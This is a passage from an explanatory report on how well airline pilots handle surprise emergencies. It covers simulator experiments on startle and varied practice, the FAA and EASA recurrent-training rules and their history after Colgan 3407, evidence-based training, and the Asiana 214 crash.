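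Announced checks are still useful, because a pilot who cannot recover from a stall after a briefing is unlikely to manage it without one. A pilot's job may depend on the result, so everyone should face a task of similar difficulty, which is hard to ensure with surprises. An airline can therefore keep its checks predictable and put the surprises into training, as long as it does not take a pass as proof that the pilot would recognise the same emergency without warning.

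### Familiar emergencies in an unfamiliar form

The year before their experiment on hand flying appeared, Casner and Geven published another with the airline pilot Kent Williams. They tested 18 active Boeing 747 pilots, nine captains and nine first officers, on three emergencies that airline pilots practise: a stall, an engine failure on take-off, and low-level wind shear (a sudden change of wind near the ground).

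All 18 pilots responded correctly every time when emergencies came in the form used in training, according to a Human Factors and Ergonomics Society press release, *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015). When the same emergencies came in unfamiliar forms, the pilots frequently struggled or made critical errors. Kinney adds that their responses varied more and that some pilots could not tell what was happening. Geven explained that pilots have to learn to recognise an emergency in its many forms, which ordinary drills do not teach.

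Kinney criticised the researchers for telling the pilots that their personal skill was not being assessed, which may have reduced their effort. Kinney also objected that each pilot flew with a colleague who worked for the researchers and acted only on request, whereas real crews solve problems together. Both conditions presumably also applied to the routine emergencies, which the pilots handled without error, so they are unlikely to explain the whole difference. Having a colleague who did not volunteer help may still have been a greater handicap when the pilot had a puzzle to solve.

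Pilots face unfamiliar versions of familiar emergencies in service. Most of the rejected take-offs they practise in the simulator are for engine failure. Aviation Week's *Handling Surprises In The Real World* reviewed voluntary reports of business jets that rejected a take-off at high speed, and engine trouble had caused only 2 of 175. Burst tyres and animals on the runway are more common causes. The article also cites an analysis by Boeing engineers of 69 rejected take-offs, which concluded that the crews had misjudged the cause in just over half. The 69 cases came from a study of aircraft that ran off the end of the runway, so mistakes are probably more common among them than among rejected take-offs in general.

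### The same stall with and without warning

The 747 experiment changed both the form of the emergencies and the pilots' expectations, so it cannot show how much surprise alone harms performance. Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, kept the emergency the same and changed only what the pilots expected.

Twenty airline pilots, averaging about 7,000 flying hours, had a briefing on stall recovery and practised eight upsets in a moving simulator, four of them stalls. Each pilot then faced the same stall twice. A tailwind cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds while the simulator secretly trimmed the nose upwards. Before one stall, the researchers told the pilot that it would happen over a particular landmark. Before the other, they said that the experiment had moved on to illusions of movement, and asked the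 pilot to climb at the landmark and pay attention to the sensation. Just before this stall, they asked for a rating on a sickness scale mounted low beside the thrust levers, and the stall began while the pilot was looking at the scale. Half of the pilots had the surprise stall first.

On average, the pilots took 2.0 seconds to respond to the announced stall and 4.1 seconds to respond to the surprise one. They also followed the recovery procedure less well in the surprise stall. The table shows how many of the 20 pilots met each of four criteria.

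| Part of the recovery | Announced | Surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnected the automatic thrust at least two seconds before using the controls | 11 | 6 |
| Lowered the nose before making any large roll or rudder input | 16 | 6 |
| Reacted promptly to the stick shaker and did not set it off again | 10 | 5 |
| Used the trim to help lower the nose | 9 | 3 |

No pilot met more of the criteria when surprised than when warned, and five met three fewer. All the pilots still recovered in both conditions, and they lost an average of only 186 feet more height when surprised. That difference would hardly matter at cruising altitude, but it could matter close to the ground.

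Kinney objected that the researchers had distracted the pilots as well as surprising them, so either could have caused the errors. This is a strong objection to the response times, since a pilot has to look up from a sickness scale before noticing that the speed has dropped. Distraction explains less well why ten fewer pilots lowered the nose first, because those who failed to do so had already begun to respond. The pilots pointed to their expectations. One said he had a different "mental image" of the task and had to switch. Others said the distraction was realistic.

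The training was also short. Only half of the pilots met the stick-shaker criterion even when they knew the stall was coming, and Landman and colleagues acknowledged that full proficiency might have protected them from surprise. There is some reason to doubt this, because most pilots in the 2014 experiment failed even though they had trained to proficiency. But that experiment did not include an announced stall in the same setting for comparison.

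### How surprise disrupts a practised response

Landman's group explains these results with the idea of a frame, taken from research on how people make sense of events. A frame is a person's current understanding of a situation, and it guides where they look and how they interpret what they see. A pilot who expects a stall already has the right frame and recalls the recovery procedure when the warning comes, but one who expects a motion illusion may take the same sensations for part of the demonstration. Replacing the frame takes deliberate reasoning, which is hard under stress, and a hurried person may settle on a wrong one. Aviation Week gives the example of TransAsia flight 235 in 2015, whose crew misdiagnosed a fault in the right engine and shut down the left one, which was working normally. The crash killed most of the people on board.

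Stress can also narrow attention. Kinney measured the eye movements and heart rates of students, private pilots and commercial pilots in a fixed-base simulator. When an engine failed without warning, their hearts beat faster, their pupils widened, and their gaze suggested that they were focusing on a few things and neglecting the rest. Their different responses to an unexpected stall suggested that they had not recognised it. They flew worse in both unexpected events than in the announced versions. Those who flew badly were not the most aroused, which suggests that even a calm pilot can fail by not knowing what is happening.

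*Pathological Reactions* (Martin, Murray and Bates, 2013) is about more extreme responses to startle, in which pilots freeze or deny what is happening. In a later experiment that Kinney describes, Martin's group played a fire bell and a loud bang just before pilots had to decide whether to land, and about a third of them performed worse. The researchers took no physiological measurements, so they could not tell whether the noise had startled these pilots or had only confused them because there was no fire.

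*Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* (Chen, Landman and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to separate startle from surprise. In the study, 26 professional pilots flew eight short scenarios in a simulated light aircraft. Some involved a bright lightning flash, a blank display, shifting cargo or a failed engine, and two were uneventful. While flying, the pilots heard a series of numbers and pressed a button once for odd and twice for even. Slow answers indicated that the event was taking up their attention. Afterwards, the pilots rated how startled and how surprised they had been on five-point scales.

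Each extra point on the startle scale slowed pilots' answers by 49 milliseconds, after allowing for differences between pilots and between scenarios. Surprise had no significant effect of its own. These results are not a good reason for trainers to concentrate on startle. Even the full range of the scale corresponds to only about a fifth of a second, whereas the engine failure slowed answers by 257 milliseconds compared with a normal take-off and lowered accuracy by about 25 percentage points. Pilots had to correct the aircraft's swing by hand in that scenario, which probably used up much of their attention. The button task also measured spare attention, so a pilot could answer promptly while misunderstanding what had failed. Chen and colleagues suspect that their surprises were too simple to require much rethinking, and that real emergencies startle pilots more than their simulator did.

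Pilots with more flying hours slowed down less in this experiment (a correlation of about −0.6). Kinney had found no significant difference between students, intermediate pilots and experts. Experience may free up attention by making flying easier, without helping a pilot recognise an unfamiliar fault.

### Unpredictable and varied practice

If pilots fail because they cannot recognise the emergency, they need practice in recognising it. The Dutch researchers tested this in 2018. According to Inside Science, they told one group of pilots which control problems to expect and left another group to work the problems out. The researchers assigned ten airline pilots to each group, mostly at random, but moved a few to balance experience.

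Both groups flew 14 practice runs with a failed engine or a faulty rudder in a simulated twin-propeller light aircraft, which was unfamiliar to most of them. The predictable group knew what would fail and flew the same failure several times in a row. The varied group knew only that something would fail. After the first run of each pair, the researchers explained the fault and how to respond, and the pilots then flew a second version. The faults alternated, and the timing, the wind and the side of the aircraft that failed also changed.

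The final test combined the practised faults in a new way. On take-off from a different airport, the right engine gradually lost most of its power, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. Below about 80 knots the remaining controls could not hold the aircraft straight against the uneven thrust, so the pilots had to land fast or with little power, which nobody had taught them. Nine of the ten pilots in the varied group landed on the runway, compared with two in the predictable group. Four of the predictable group lost control in the air, and three responded by adding power, which made the thrust more uneven.

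This difference is very large, but it comes from a small experiment. The groups did not differ significantly in how quickly they named the faults, but the varied group found the events easier to understand and used less power near the critical speed. This suggests that they had learned how thrust, speed and control affect each other. Changing the details of an exercise may help because trainees have to notice which features stay the same. Mixing the faults also prevents them from assuming that the last solution will work again.

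The same pilots also faced a fault unrelated to their practice, in which the airspeed display fell steadily below the true speed. The varied group took 118 seconds on average to identify it and the predictable group took 136, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Varied practice therefore seems to have taught pilots about uneven thrust, but there is no sign that it helped them cope with surprises in general. An airline would probably have to vary the practice for each type of failure. The test also came soon after the practice, so it cannot show whether the advantage would last until the next recurrent session.

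Varied practice can make trainees look worse while they are learning. The varied group took longer to identify the failures during practice, and three of its pilots lost roll control at some point. An instructor comparing the two groups during practice might well have preferred the predictable method, whose pilots did far worse in the test. An airline should therefore judge a training method by testing pilots later on a version of the problem they have not seen.

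A later experiment suggests that pilots should also see how an emergency develops. Landman (2023) compared two ways of practising stalls in a moving simulator. One group of pilots flew into the stall themselves and delayed the recovery. The other group started from a paused simulation, already in the stall, and had to recover as soon as it resumed. In a later surprise test, the pilots who had flown into the stall pushed the nose down less aggressively, although they felt more time pressure. They also recognised the signs of a stall better, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. The procedure is to respond to a stall at once, so an instructor would have to make clear that pilots should delay the recovery only in training.

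### Can a simulator surprise anyone?

Pilots expect trouble in a simulator, and an interviewee told Inside Science that they can often guess what will happen because the sessions follow a pattern. David Woods, who studies how people work with complex machines, told Aviation Week that pilots respond faster in the simulator, and that a response that takes 5 to 10 seconds there might take twice as long in reality. In eight real rejected take-offs, pilots took between 4.1 and 9.2 seconds to react, but the magazine gives no simulator times for the same events, so these figures can't be used to test his claim.

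A simulated surprise can be useful even if it is weaker than a real one. Pilots in Landman's experiment rated the unannounced stall 8.4 out of 10 for surprise, compared with 1.4 for the announced one, and the surprise was enough to worsen their technique. Their anxiety ratings hardly differed between the two stalls, so the simulator reproduced the confusion of an emergency better than the fear. If fear also worsens performance, the experiment underestimates how much a real emergency would impair pilots.

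Surprise training also has to be tested mostly in simulators, because fatal accidents are too rare for any airline to tell from its own record whether the training works. According to *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity*, a study of trainee pilots, airliners now have about 0.14 fatal accidents per million flights.

Instructors can make an emergency less expected by briefing the crew for something else. Landman's group did this with the motion illusions, and Rosenkrans (2015), in *Startle Update*, reported on European researchers who put unexpected threats into a flight the crew had planned. But each deception works only once, and pilots talk to their colleagues. The 2018 method is easier to repeat because it did not rely on deception. The varied group knew that something would fail but had to find out what. An instructor can change the fault, its timing and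 the weather far more often than they can invent a convincing false briefing.

Harsh scenarios might also damage pilots' confidence. In the 2018 experiment, both groups rated the practice close to the maximum for interest and enjoyment, which is mildly reassuring. But the researchers did not measure confidence, and pilots probably find it less upsetting to lose control of an unfamiliar light aircraft than of the type they fly for a living. Instructors can reduce the risk by explaining each failure and letting the pilot try again, as the researchers did, and by keeping these exercises out of the proficiency check. Some loss of confidence may be healthy, since Gillen's pilots had overrated their own flying.

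### Methods for calming down

Another approach is to train pilots to manage the reaction itself, whatever the emergency. Field, Boland and colleagues (2018), in *Startle Effect Management*, published by EASA, set out to develop a technique for this and a session for teaching it. In one method of this kind, the pilot (1) takes a deep breath, sits up and relaxes the shoulders and hands, (2) reads out the basic flight information, (3) forms a theory about the problem, and (4) makes a plan and carries it out. The second and third steps could help a pilot replace a wrong frame, because they put facts before explanations.

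A pilot taught a calming method may start breathing deeply when the aircraft needs an immediate response. Aviation Week describes simulator tests run after a fatal helicopter crash in Missouri in 2011. When the engine stopped at cruising speed, the pilot had about two seconds to make the right control movements before the helicopter became unrecoverable. A calming method can help only once the aircraft is stable, so pilots need a practised first response for the few emergencies that leave no time to think.

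Some airline pilots already use such methods in service. Vlaskamp, Landman and colleagues interviewed ten of them (*Airline Pilots' Perceived Operational Benefit of a Startle and Surprise Management Method*) and followed this with a survey (*Recovery from startle and surprise*, 2025). Pilots' accounts can show whether they remember the method under pressure and find it practical, but not whether they would have handled the event worse without it. To find that out, researchers would have to compare trained and untrained pilots in the same unannounced emergencies and score their first response separately from their later decisions.

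### Hours in which nothing happens

A real takeover may follow hours of quiet supervision. The crew of flight 447 had been in the air for more than three and a half hours when the autopilot disconnected. After that long, a supervisor may be tired or thinking about something else, and may have lost the running picture of the machine that Bainbridge described.

The surprise experiments reproduced very little of the conditions of a real takeover. Landman's pilots had been flying level by hand for only about three minutes before the stall, so they did not have to switch from supervising to flying, as a takeover requires. Chen's pilots flew eight short airport circuits in a session of about two hours.

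The long simulator sessions in the 2014 experiment by Casner and colleagues came closest to hours of uneventful cruise followed by a single failure. But the flying included a series of tests, and the researchers' regular questions about what the pilots were thinking must have broken up the monotony.

Cost is the main obstacle. Suppose a four-hour session has room for eight emergencies. If the crew first has to supervise a quiet flight for three hours, only two will fit into the last hour, and the airline will need four sessions to cover all eight. Pilots would also soon learn that a long quiet stretch in the simulator ends in a failure. To prevent this, the airline would also have to pay for some sessions in which nothing went wrong.

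A cheaper substitute is to let pilots believe that the demanding part of the session is over. The pilots in Landman's study said the supposed start of a new phase had taken them out of "performance mode", and they felt unprepared when the stall came. An instructor could get a similar effect by introducing a failure during a seemingly routine flight home after the last exercise. The pilots would be off their guard, but they would not be as tired as on a night flight, and they would have been flying manually only minutes before.

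## Aviation rules: what must be practised, and how often

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets minimum standards for airline pilots worldwide. Its Annex 6 requires airlines to check each pilot's flying technique and emergency procedures twice within any one-year period. Two similar checks within four months are not enough to meet this requirement. Pilots must also have made three take-offs and landings in the past 90 days. Each country writes these standards into its own law and may depart from them if it notifies ICAO.

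### The American minimum

American airlines operate under Part 121 of the federal aviation regulations. The table gives the longest interval Part 121 allowed for each task in July 2026, according to the eCFR, the online edition of the regulations. "Slow flight" means flying just above the speed at which the stall warning goes off.

| Task | Captain | First officer | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three take-offs and landings | 90 days | 90 days | aircraft, or full flight simulator of Level B or higher |
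| Recurrent flight training | 6 months | 12 months | aircraft or approved simulator; a proficiency check can replace most of it |
| Proficiency check | 12 months, plus a check or simulator course every 6 | a check or line-oriented training every 24 months, and a check or any simulator course every 12 | aircraft or approved simulator |
| Line check | 12 months | none | aircraft, on an ordinary route |
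| Approach to a stall | 6 months | 12 months | as for the proficiency check |
| Slow flight, unreliable airspeed, hand-flown departure and arrival | 24 months | 24 months | full flight simulator, Level C or higher |
| Recovery from an upset and from a full stall | 24 months | 24 months | full flight simulator, Level C or higher |
| Recovery from a bounced landing | 36 months | 36 months | full flight simulator, Level C or higher |

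The most recent amendment to these sections, the FAA's *Removal of Check Pilot Medical Certificate Requirement* (2024), concerned the pilots who conduct the checks and did not change the intervals.

Airlines can often substitute simulator training for proficiency checks. A captain can take a check every January and a simulator course, with at least four hours at the controls, every July. A first officer needs only one session a year, half of what ICAO requires, and under this rule it never has to be a check. The first officer can alternate between any approved simulator course one year and line-oriented flight training the next, in which a complete crew flies two realistic flight segments and deals with problems on the way.

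A pilot who fails a manoeuvre during a proficiency check can receive extra training on the spot, repeat the manoeuvre and pass. This is sensible if the aim is to ensure that pilots leave competent, but it makes a pass weak evidence of how well the pilot performed on the first attempt.

The gaps between sessions can also be longer than the stated intervals. According to the eCFR's *Training Program*, a session counts as on time if the pilot attends in the calendar month before or after the month it is due. A captain who attends one six-monthly session a month early and the next a month late can therefore go almost nine months between them, and any pilot can go almost 27 months between stall recoveries.

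The three-landing requirement sets no minimum amount of hand flying during the approach, and pilots can make all three landings in a simulator. The eCFR's *Pilot qualification* requires pilots who miss the 90-day limit to make three take-offs and landings under supervision. One take-off must include a simulated engine failure, and one landing must follow an instrument approach in the worst visibility the airline is approved for. The rule therefore gives pilots who lapse more emergency practice than those who stay current.

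### From flight 3407 to the 2013 rule

On 12 January 2009, the FAA proposed a general overhaul of airline training. One month later, Colgan Air flight 3407 crashed near Buffalo. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) named the captain's pull on the control column as the probable cause. It also found that neither pilot had noticed the airspeed falling.

The FAA's *Qualification, Service, and Use of Crewmembers and Aircraft Dispatchers* (2013), the rule that eventually followed, explains that airlines previously had to train pilots to respond to the first signs of a stall, but not to recover from a full stall or an upset. The Colgan crew had responded wrongly to both the stick shaker and the stick pusher, which pushes the control column forward to prevent a stall.

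In August 2010 Congress ordered the FAA to close this gap. The law required classroom and flight training in recognising, avoiding and recovering from stalls and upsets. It also required airlines to give remedial training to pilots who had failed checks or performed badly. The FAA published a revised proposal in May 2011 and the final rule in November 2013, but gave airlines until 12 March 2019 to comply. The Flight Safety Foundation reported that when the FAA issued the rule, many simulators still lacked the data to reproduce full stalls and upsets.

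The FAA originally planned to grade pilots on recovering from upsets and full stalls. Atlas Air, a cargo airline, argued that grading upset recovery would not improve pilots' responses and could do harm. The FAA agreed that success was hard to measure because upsets vary so much. It also worried that a graded full stall would teach pilots to ignore the early warnings. Pilots therefore practise full stalls with an instructor's guidance, and examiners test only the approach to a stall.

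In November 2001, American Airlines flight 587 crashed in New York after the first officer reacted to turbulence from another aircraft with large rudder movements, which tore off the tail fin. All 260 people on board and five on the ground died. The NTSB found that the airline's simulator upset exercise, which used an excessive bank angle, could have given him an exaggerated idea of such turbulence and taught him to respond too aggressively. The 2013 rule therefore requires training for simulator instructors on the limits of the simulator's motion and data.

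Pilots had practised the approach to a stall for decades, but the test standard called for a "minimal loss of altitude". This target was misleading because a pilot who concentrates on holding altitude may be reluctant to lower the nose. The FAA warned in 2010 that people could misinterpret the phrase. It later removed the phrase from the standard, made an immediate reduction in the angle of attack the main criterion, and recommended that one of the three practice stalls begin with the autopilot engaged. Correcting the target probably did more good than more frequent practice would have.

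The FAA believed that the new training would probably have mitigated the Colgan accident, but it also thought that the stick shaker had surprised the captain. These judgements are hard to reconcile, because an instructor-guided stall involves little surprise.

The pilots' union also asked the FAA to require separate training for stalls at high altitude, where an aircraft handles differently. The FAA agreed that handling differs but covered high-altitude practice only in guidance, which is not legally binding, as it notes in its advice on upsets. A US airline can therefore comply with Part 121 without having its pilots practise the kind of high-altitude stall that flight 447 entered.

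### Where the American intervals came from

In its 2011 proposal, the FAA set an interval of either 9 or 36 months for each new exercise, and 9 months for the approach to a stall. Several commenters objected to the total amount of recurrent training, but none objected specifically to these intervals. The FAA changed them anyway to fit the existing schedule of training sessions, which captains attend every six months and first officers every year. It made the hand-flying exercises more frequent and the stall and upset recoveries less frequent, so that pilots could practise them together every 24 months.

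The FAA said its 24-month interval for upset recovery met the recommendation of an expert committee, set up under the 2010 law, that crews practise it at least every 36 months. The agency also wanted to spend more of the available time on prevention, because the further an aircraft has departed from its intended path, the less likely the crew is to recover it. It chose 36 months for bounced landings by balancing the potential risk against how often they happen.

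None of these reasons concerns how long pilots retain the skill. An event's risk and frequency determine how much training it deserves, but the interval between training sessions is too long if pilots lose the skill before the next one, however rare the event is.

Using the invented figures from earlier, a score of 0.95 after training and a floor of 0.80, the formula for the longest safe interval allows 24 months only if k is at least about 140 months. This means pilots could lose no more than about 0.7 percent of their current score each month. The FAA cited no measurement of this rate for stalls, upsets or false airspeed readings. Its main evidence was a list of 11 accidents between 1988 and 2009 that the training might have prevented or made less severe. The list is a good reason to teach these exercises, but it doesn't help decide whether pilots should repeat them after 12, 24 or 36 months.

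The older intervals have even less research behind them. The rules that the FAA (2008) published before the Colgan crash set the same 12-month and 6-month limits for captains. By 1965, American airline pilots already needed three take-offs and landings in 90 days. Captains had a proficiency check every six months, and after the first one they could replace alternate checks with a simulator course of at least four hours. First officers in two-pilot crews had a check every 12 months.

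Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer did not publish their experiment on forgetting instrument flying until 1971, so it cannot have been the basis for these numbers. The job has also changed. An airline pilot in 1965 had no flight management computer, and routine work probably supplied much of the navigation practice that pilots now get only in a simulator, if at all. An interval that was adequate then might be too long today.

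### Training to proficiency: the Advanced Qualification Program

American airlines can replace much of this fixed schedule with an Advanced Qualification Program (AQP), a training programme that the airline designs and the FAA approves. The AQP grew out of a task force of regulators, airlines and unions that met in 1987 to discuss crew performance. The FAA first allowed such programmes in 1990 under a special regulation, and added them permanently to its rules in 2005. They are voluntary, but most large American airlines use them.

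The conventional rules specify "programmed hours", a minimum amount of instruction in a subject. A jet pilot needs 24 hours of recurrent ground training a year, plus half an hour on stalls and upsets. Hours are easy to inspect, but two pilots can learn very different amounts in the same 24 hours. The FAA's guidance for airlines, *Advanced Qualification Program* (2017), describes the alternative, in which pilots train until they meet a defined standard.

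Under the systems approach to training, an airline first breaks the pilot's job down into tasks and identifies the knowledge and skills each requires. It then writes a standard for every task, stating the performance required, the flight conditions and the method of evaluation. It builds a curriculum from these standards and tries it out on a small group before introducing it more widely. It then has to keep collecting data on pilots' performance and revise the curriculum if the data show a weakness.

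The evaluations also differ from a conventional check. The FAA objects that traditional training splits a simulator session into separate manoeuvres, whereas most accidents result from a chain of errors that builds up during a flight. In a line operational evaluation, the crew flies a realistic trip in the simulator, and the evaluator grades technical skill together with communication, decisions and the division of work.

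An AQP runs in a cycle of at most 24 months, divided into at least two evaluation periods of equal length. Every pilot receives training and a proficiency evaluation in each period. The FAA can extend the cycle to 36 months if the airline shows that this is warranted. With two periods in a cycle, a pilot would then have 18 months between evaluations, rather than at most 12. Captains also have a line check in the middle of each evaluation period. Alternatively, the airline can use unannounced line checks if every captain gets at least one every 24 months and the number of checks each year is at least half the number of captains.

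AQP also includes the only routine measurement of skill decay in the American rules, the "first look", which is an unbriefed test of selected tasks like the one Gillen used. The eCFR defines its purpose as finding trends of degraded proficiency caused partly by the length of the interval between sessions. If first-look results get worse after an airline lengthens its cycle, the airline has a direct warning that the new interval is too long.

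A first look can detect lost skills only in the tasks the airline selects. For example, a first look at a raw-data approach cannot show whether pilots have forgotten how to deal with false airspeed readings. Pilots may also learn from colleagues which tasks to expect, and prepare.

An airline that wants to replace a conventional requirement must show that its programme provides an equivalent level of safety. This protects against a programme that is clearly worse than the old one, but it does not establish that either is good enough, because nobody derived the conventional intervals from measurements of skill retention. Airlines can also ask the FAA to keep their AQP data confidential as commercial information, so outside researchers may never see the results that could show whether either is adequate.

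### Europe's six-monthly check

In the European Union, captains and first officers normally take an operator proficiency check every six months. It includes a rejected take-off, an engine failure just after the aircraft is committed to taking off, and, with one engine out, an approach, a missed approach and a landing. To keep the aircraft type on their licence, pilots also need a yearly proficiency check, which airlines can combine with one of the operator's checks. They also need a yearly line check on an ordinary flight.

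EASA expects airlines to cover all the major system failures in recurrent simulator training within three years. Pilots practise preventing and recovering from upsets, including stalls, at least every 12 months, and complete the full list of these exercises within three years. This largely meets BEA's request, made after flight 447, for specific and regular stall exercises. These intervals are part of EASA's "acceptable means of compliance", so an airline can use another method if it shows that the method meets the underlying rule.

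European first officers have twice as many compulsory sessions as their American colleagues, but not necessarily more practice with a given failure. A pilot with two sessions a year may face a particular system failure only once every three years. The European interval of six months matches ICAO's requirement for two checks a year, but the same interval applies to skills that fade at different rates.

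### Evidence-based training

ICAO's *Manual of Evidence-based Training*, published in 2013, proposed a different way to choose the content of recurrent sessions. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade association, had led the collection of the evidence from accident and incident reports, flight data recordings, and notes by observers who had watched crews on ordinary flights. The analysts treated different generations of aircraft separately, because crews face different problems in an early jet with few computers than in a modern Airbus.

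The manual uses this evidence to list training topics and set a frequency for each. Crews practise a topic in every module, once a year, or once every three years, depending on how much the evidence suggests that training can reduce the risk. Manual aircraft control is part of every module, and surprise is a separate topic. Each airline adds information from its own flights and training results, so an airline with many unstable approaches can give its crews more practice in breaking them off.

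European rules adopted in December 2020 allow a full evidence-based training programme to replace the six-monthly operator proficiency check. An airline must first have at least three years' experience with a mixed programme, which combines some evidence-based training with the conventional checks. Under the full programme, pilots complete two modules a year, at least three months apart, and at least 48 simulator hours in three years. That comes to eight hours per module, usually in two sessions.

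Each module has three phases:

1. In the evaluation phase, the crew flies a realistic trip without having practised it. The instructor assesses their competencies and notes what each pilot needs to work on.

2. In the manoeuvres phase, pilots practise demanding set pieces, such as an engine failure on take-off, until they can do them properly. They know what is coming, and the aim is to keep the actions familiar.

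3. In the scenario phase, which takes the most time, the crew flies further realistic situations. The instructor can adapt them to the weaknesses found in the evaluation.

Separating manoeuvres from scenarios lets instructors use each for a different purpose. Repeating an engine failure five times efficiently restores the correct pedal movement, but it does not test whether the pilot recognises the failure. A long scenario leaves no time for repetition but can show how a crew divides its work. The evaluation comes before any practice, so its result, like that of a first look, also reflects what the pilot has retained since the last module.

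Instructors use a five-point scale to grade general competencies, including applying procedures, controlling the flight path by hand and with automation, solving problems, communicating and managing workload. Pilots cannot rehearse every emergency, so the training aims to develop abilities they can use in any of them.

The same idea applies to the choice of failures. An airline can group failures by what they demand from the crew, such as immediate action, a complex procedure, flying with damaged controls or managing without some of the instruments. Pilots then practise examples from each group instead of working through every system. This saves a lot of time if skill with one failure carries over to others in its group. The Dutch experiment with varied practice suggests that skill carries over only between closely related failures, so the groups should be narrow.

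Evidence-based training has changed the content of the sessions more than their timing. Crews complete two modules a year, which keeps the old six-month interval. The accident and flight data behind the programme show which problems crews encounter and handle badly, but they cannot show how performance declines between month six and month twelve.

### Fixed lists and data-driven programmes

A fixed list guarantees that every pilot practises certain tasks. An inspector can check a training record to see whether someone recovered from a full stall within the past 24 months. A fixed list matters most for emergencies too rare to stand out in any one airline's data, and for airlines that would cut training to the minimum if they could.

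Fixed lists of manoeuvres make training predictable. Kolisch, a training specialist, told the Flight Safety Foundation that practice in approaching a stall was scripted and typically hand-flown in unrealistic scenarios. He called it "choreography". Pilots who know the list can prepare for it, and the surprise experiments suggest that such preparation carries over poorly to an unannounced event. Fixed lists are also slow to change. US airlines did not have to comply with the new stall training requirements until ten years after the Colgan crash.

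With a data-driven programme, an airline could adapt its training to incidents within months. If Air France had based its training scenarios on its own crews' incident reports, it would have had good reason to move the unreliable-airspeed exercise to high altitude before flight 447 crashed.

But such a programme depends on having enough data. Suppose that 5 percent of pilots fail a first-look task, and that a longer interval doubles the rate to 10 percent. An airline that tests 1,000 pilots would expect failures to rise from 50 to 100 and would almost certainly notice, but one that tests 50 would expect a rise from two or three to five, which could easily happen by chance. Small airlines therefore have to rely on pooled data from others, whose aircraft and routes may differ from theirs.

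Instructors also have to grade to the same standard. If they become more lenient in the year when an airline lengthens its training interval, the average grade can stay level while pilots get worse. European rules require airlines with evidence-based training to check how consistently their instructors grade. Consistency is harder to check for a competency such as problem solving than for a deviation from the landing beam, which the simulator can measure. Even instructors who grade consistently can all be too generous.

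The best protection against these problems is to keep a short fixed list inside the data-driven programme, as the manoeuvres phase does. For a takeover, the list should include the few responses that pilots must make without time to think, such as lowering the nose at a stall warning. Instructors can vary the circumstances between sessions.

### Has the training reduced accidents?

The FAA justified the 2013 rule by forecasting its benefits from the 11 earlier accidents, which came from a 22-year period. Some airlines objected that this period was too long, so the FAA repeated the calculation with only the last ten years, and the estimated benefits rose by about 17 percent. The forecast therefore did not depend on including old accidents, but it does rest on the FAA's judgement that the training would have helped those crews.

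The effect of the new training is hard to judge from later accident figures. After flight 3407, American passenger airlines had no crash on that scale until January 2025, when a regional jet and an army helicopter collided over Washington. But airlines did not have to provide the new training for the first ten of those sixteen years. They were also setting up systems to find and manage their own safety risks, and from 2013 American first officers needed an airline transport pilot certificate, which requires far more experience than they had needed before.

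The number of accidents is also small. Eleven in 22 years is one every two years, so at an unchanged rate we would expect about four between March 2019 and December 2026. Even if there had been none, nobody could tell how much of the improvement came from practising stalls every 24 months, let alone whether practising every 12 months would have been better.

Regulators sometimes have figures only on how many airlines have adopted a type of training. In 2009, two airline associations told the FAA that all the members they had polled followed its advice to include bounced landings in their training. Such figures show that the training takes place, but not whether it helps pilots land more safely after a bounce.

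No known evaluation has compared accident rates, or performance in unannounced emergencies, between airlines with conventional training and those with AQP or evidence-based training. Such a comparison would have to account for differences between the airlines, because they choose these programmes themselves and those able to run them tend to be large and well organised. First-look results would be a more sensitive measure than accidents. An airline with FAA approval for a 36-month cycle could keep a random half of its pilots on a 24-month cycle and compare the two groups' first-look results, with no extra simulator time.

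## Practice on ordinary flights compared with practice in the simulator

An airline pilot spends a few days a year in the simulator but may fly for hundreds of hours. Flying even a small part of those hours by hand could give more practice than recurrent training, but with passengers on board. The 2013 crash of Asiana Airlines flight 214 can be used to argue for either kind of practice.

### Asiana 214

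On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 from Seoul was approaching San Francisco in clear weather with 307 people on board. The captain at the controls was still training on the 777. He had finished the simulator part of the course and was gaining experience on passenger flights. The instructor beside him had never supervised a trainee on a passenger flight.

The crew were flying a visual approach, in which pilots judge the descent largely by looking at the runway. They had no glideslope, the radio beam that normally shows the correct descent path. The trainee had never flown such an approach in a 777 outside the simulator, and he felt stressed about it.

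According to the NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014), air traffic control told the crew to keep to 180 knots until five nautical miles from the runway. They managed the descent badly and reached that point much too high. To descend faster, the trainee selected a different autopilot mode, but the autopilot began climbing towards the higher altitude he had set in case they had to abandon the landing. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. Pulling the levers back switched the autothrottle to "hold", a mode in which it does not control the speed. The change appeared on a display, but none of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed.

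At 500 feet, the height and speed were nearly right, but the engines were idling and the aircraft was descending at about 1,200 feet a minute instead of 700. The crew should have broken off the landing at this point, but they continued and the speed kept falling. The speed stayed below the target of 137 knots for 28 seconds before anyone added thrust, according to NTSB investigator Roger Cox in *Automation exceptions and flight path management* (2014). By then the aircraft was below 100 feet and could no longer climb away. It hit the seawall in front of the runway. Three passengers died and 49 people were seriously injured.

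No equipment had failed. The trainee had taken over thrust control without realising it and believed the autothrottle would restore the speed by itself, as it does in other modes.

Asiana wanted its pilots to use as much automation as possible. They normally left the autopilot on until the aircraft was below 1,000 feet, when it was already lined up and at the right speed. They practised visual approaches in the simulator, but the autopilot and autothrottle stayed on until about three miles from the runway, according to Aviation Week's *Trapped by Automation Policy*, also by Cox. Pilots therefore had little practice, in the air or in the simulator, at managing a long descent by hand. Another NTSB investigator, William Bramble, told Rosenkrans (2015), in *Lasting Impact*, that the thinking this requires can fade when pilots normally rely on precise guidance.

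The NTSB believed that if the pilot had flown by hand more during his 777 training, he would most likely have noticed the falling speed and added power. It also thought he would have made better use of the trim, which adjusts the tail so that the aircraft holds its speed without any push or pull on the control column. If a trimmed 777 slows down, the pilot has to pull to keep the nose up, and the unfamiliar force is a warning. This pilot never trimmed after disconnecting the autopilot, a habit he may have brought from the Airbus A320, in which he did not trim by hand. He was already pulling with a force of 15 to 20 pounds at the correct speed, so he was less likely to notice a few pounds more.

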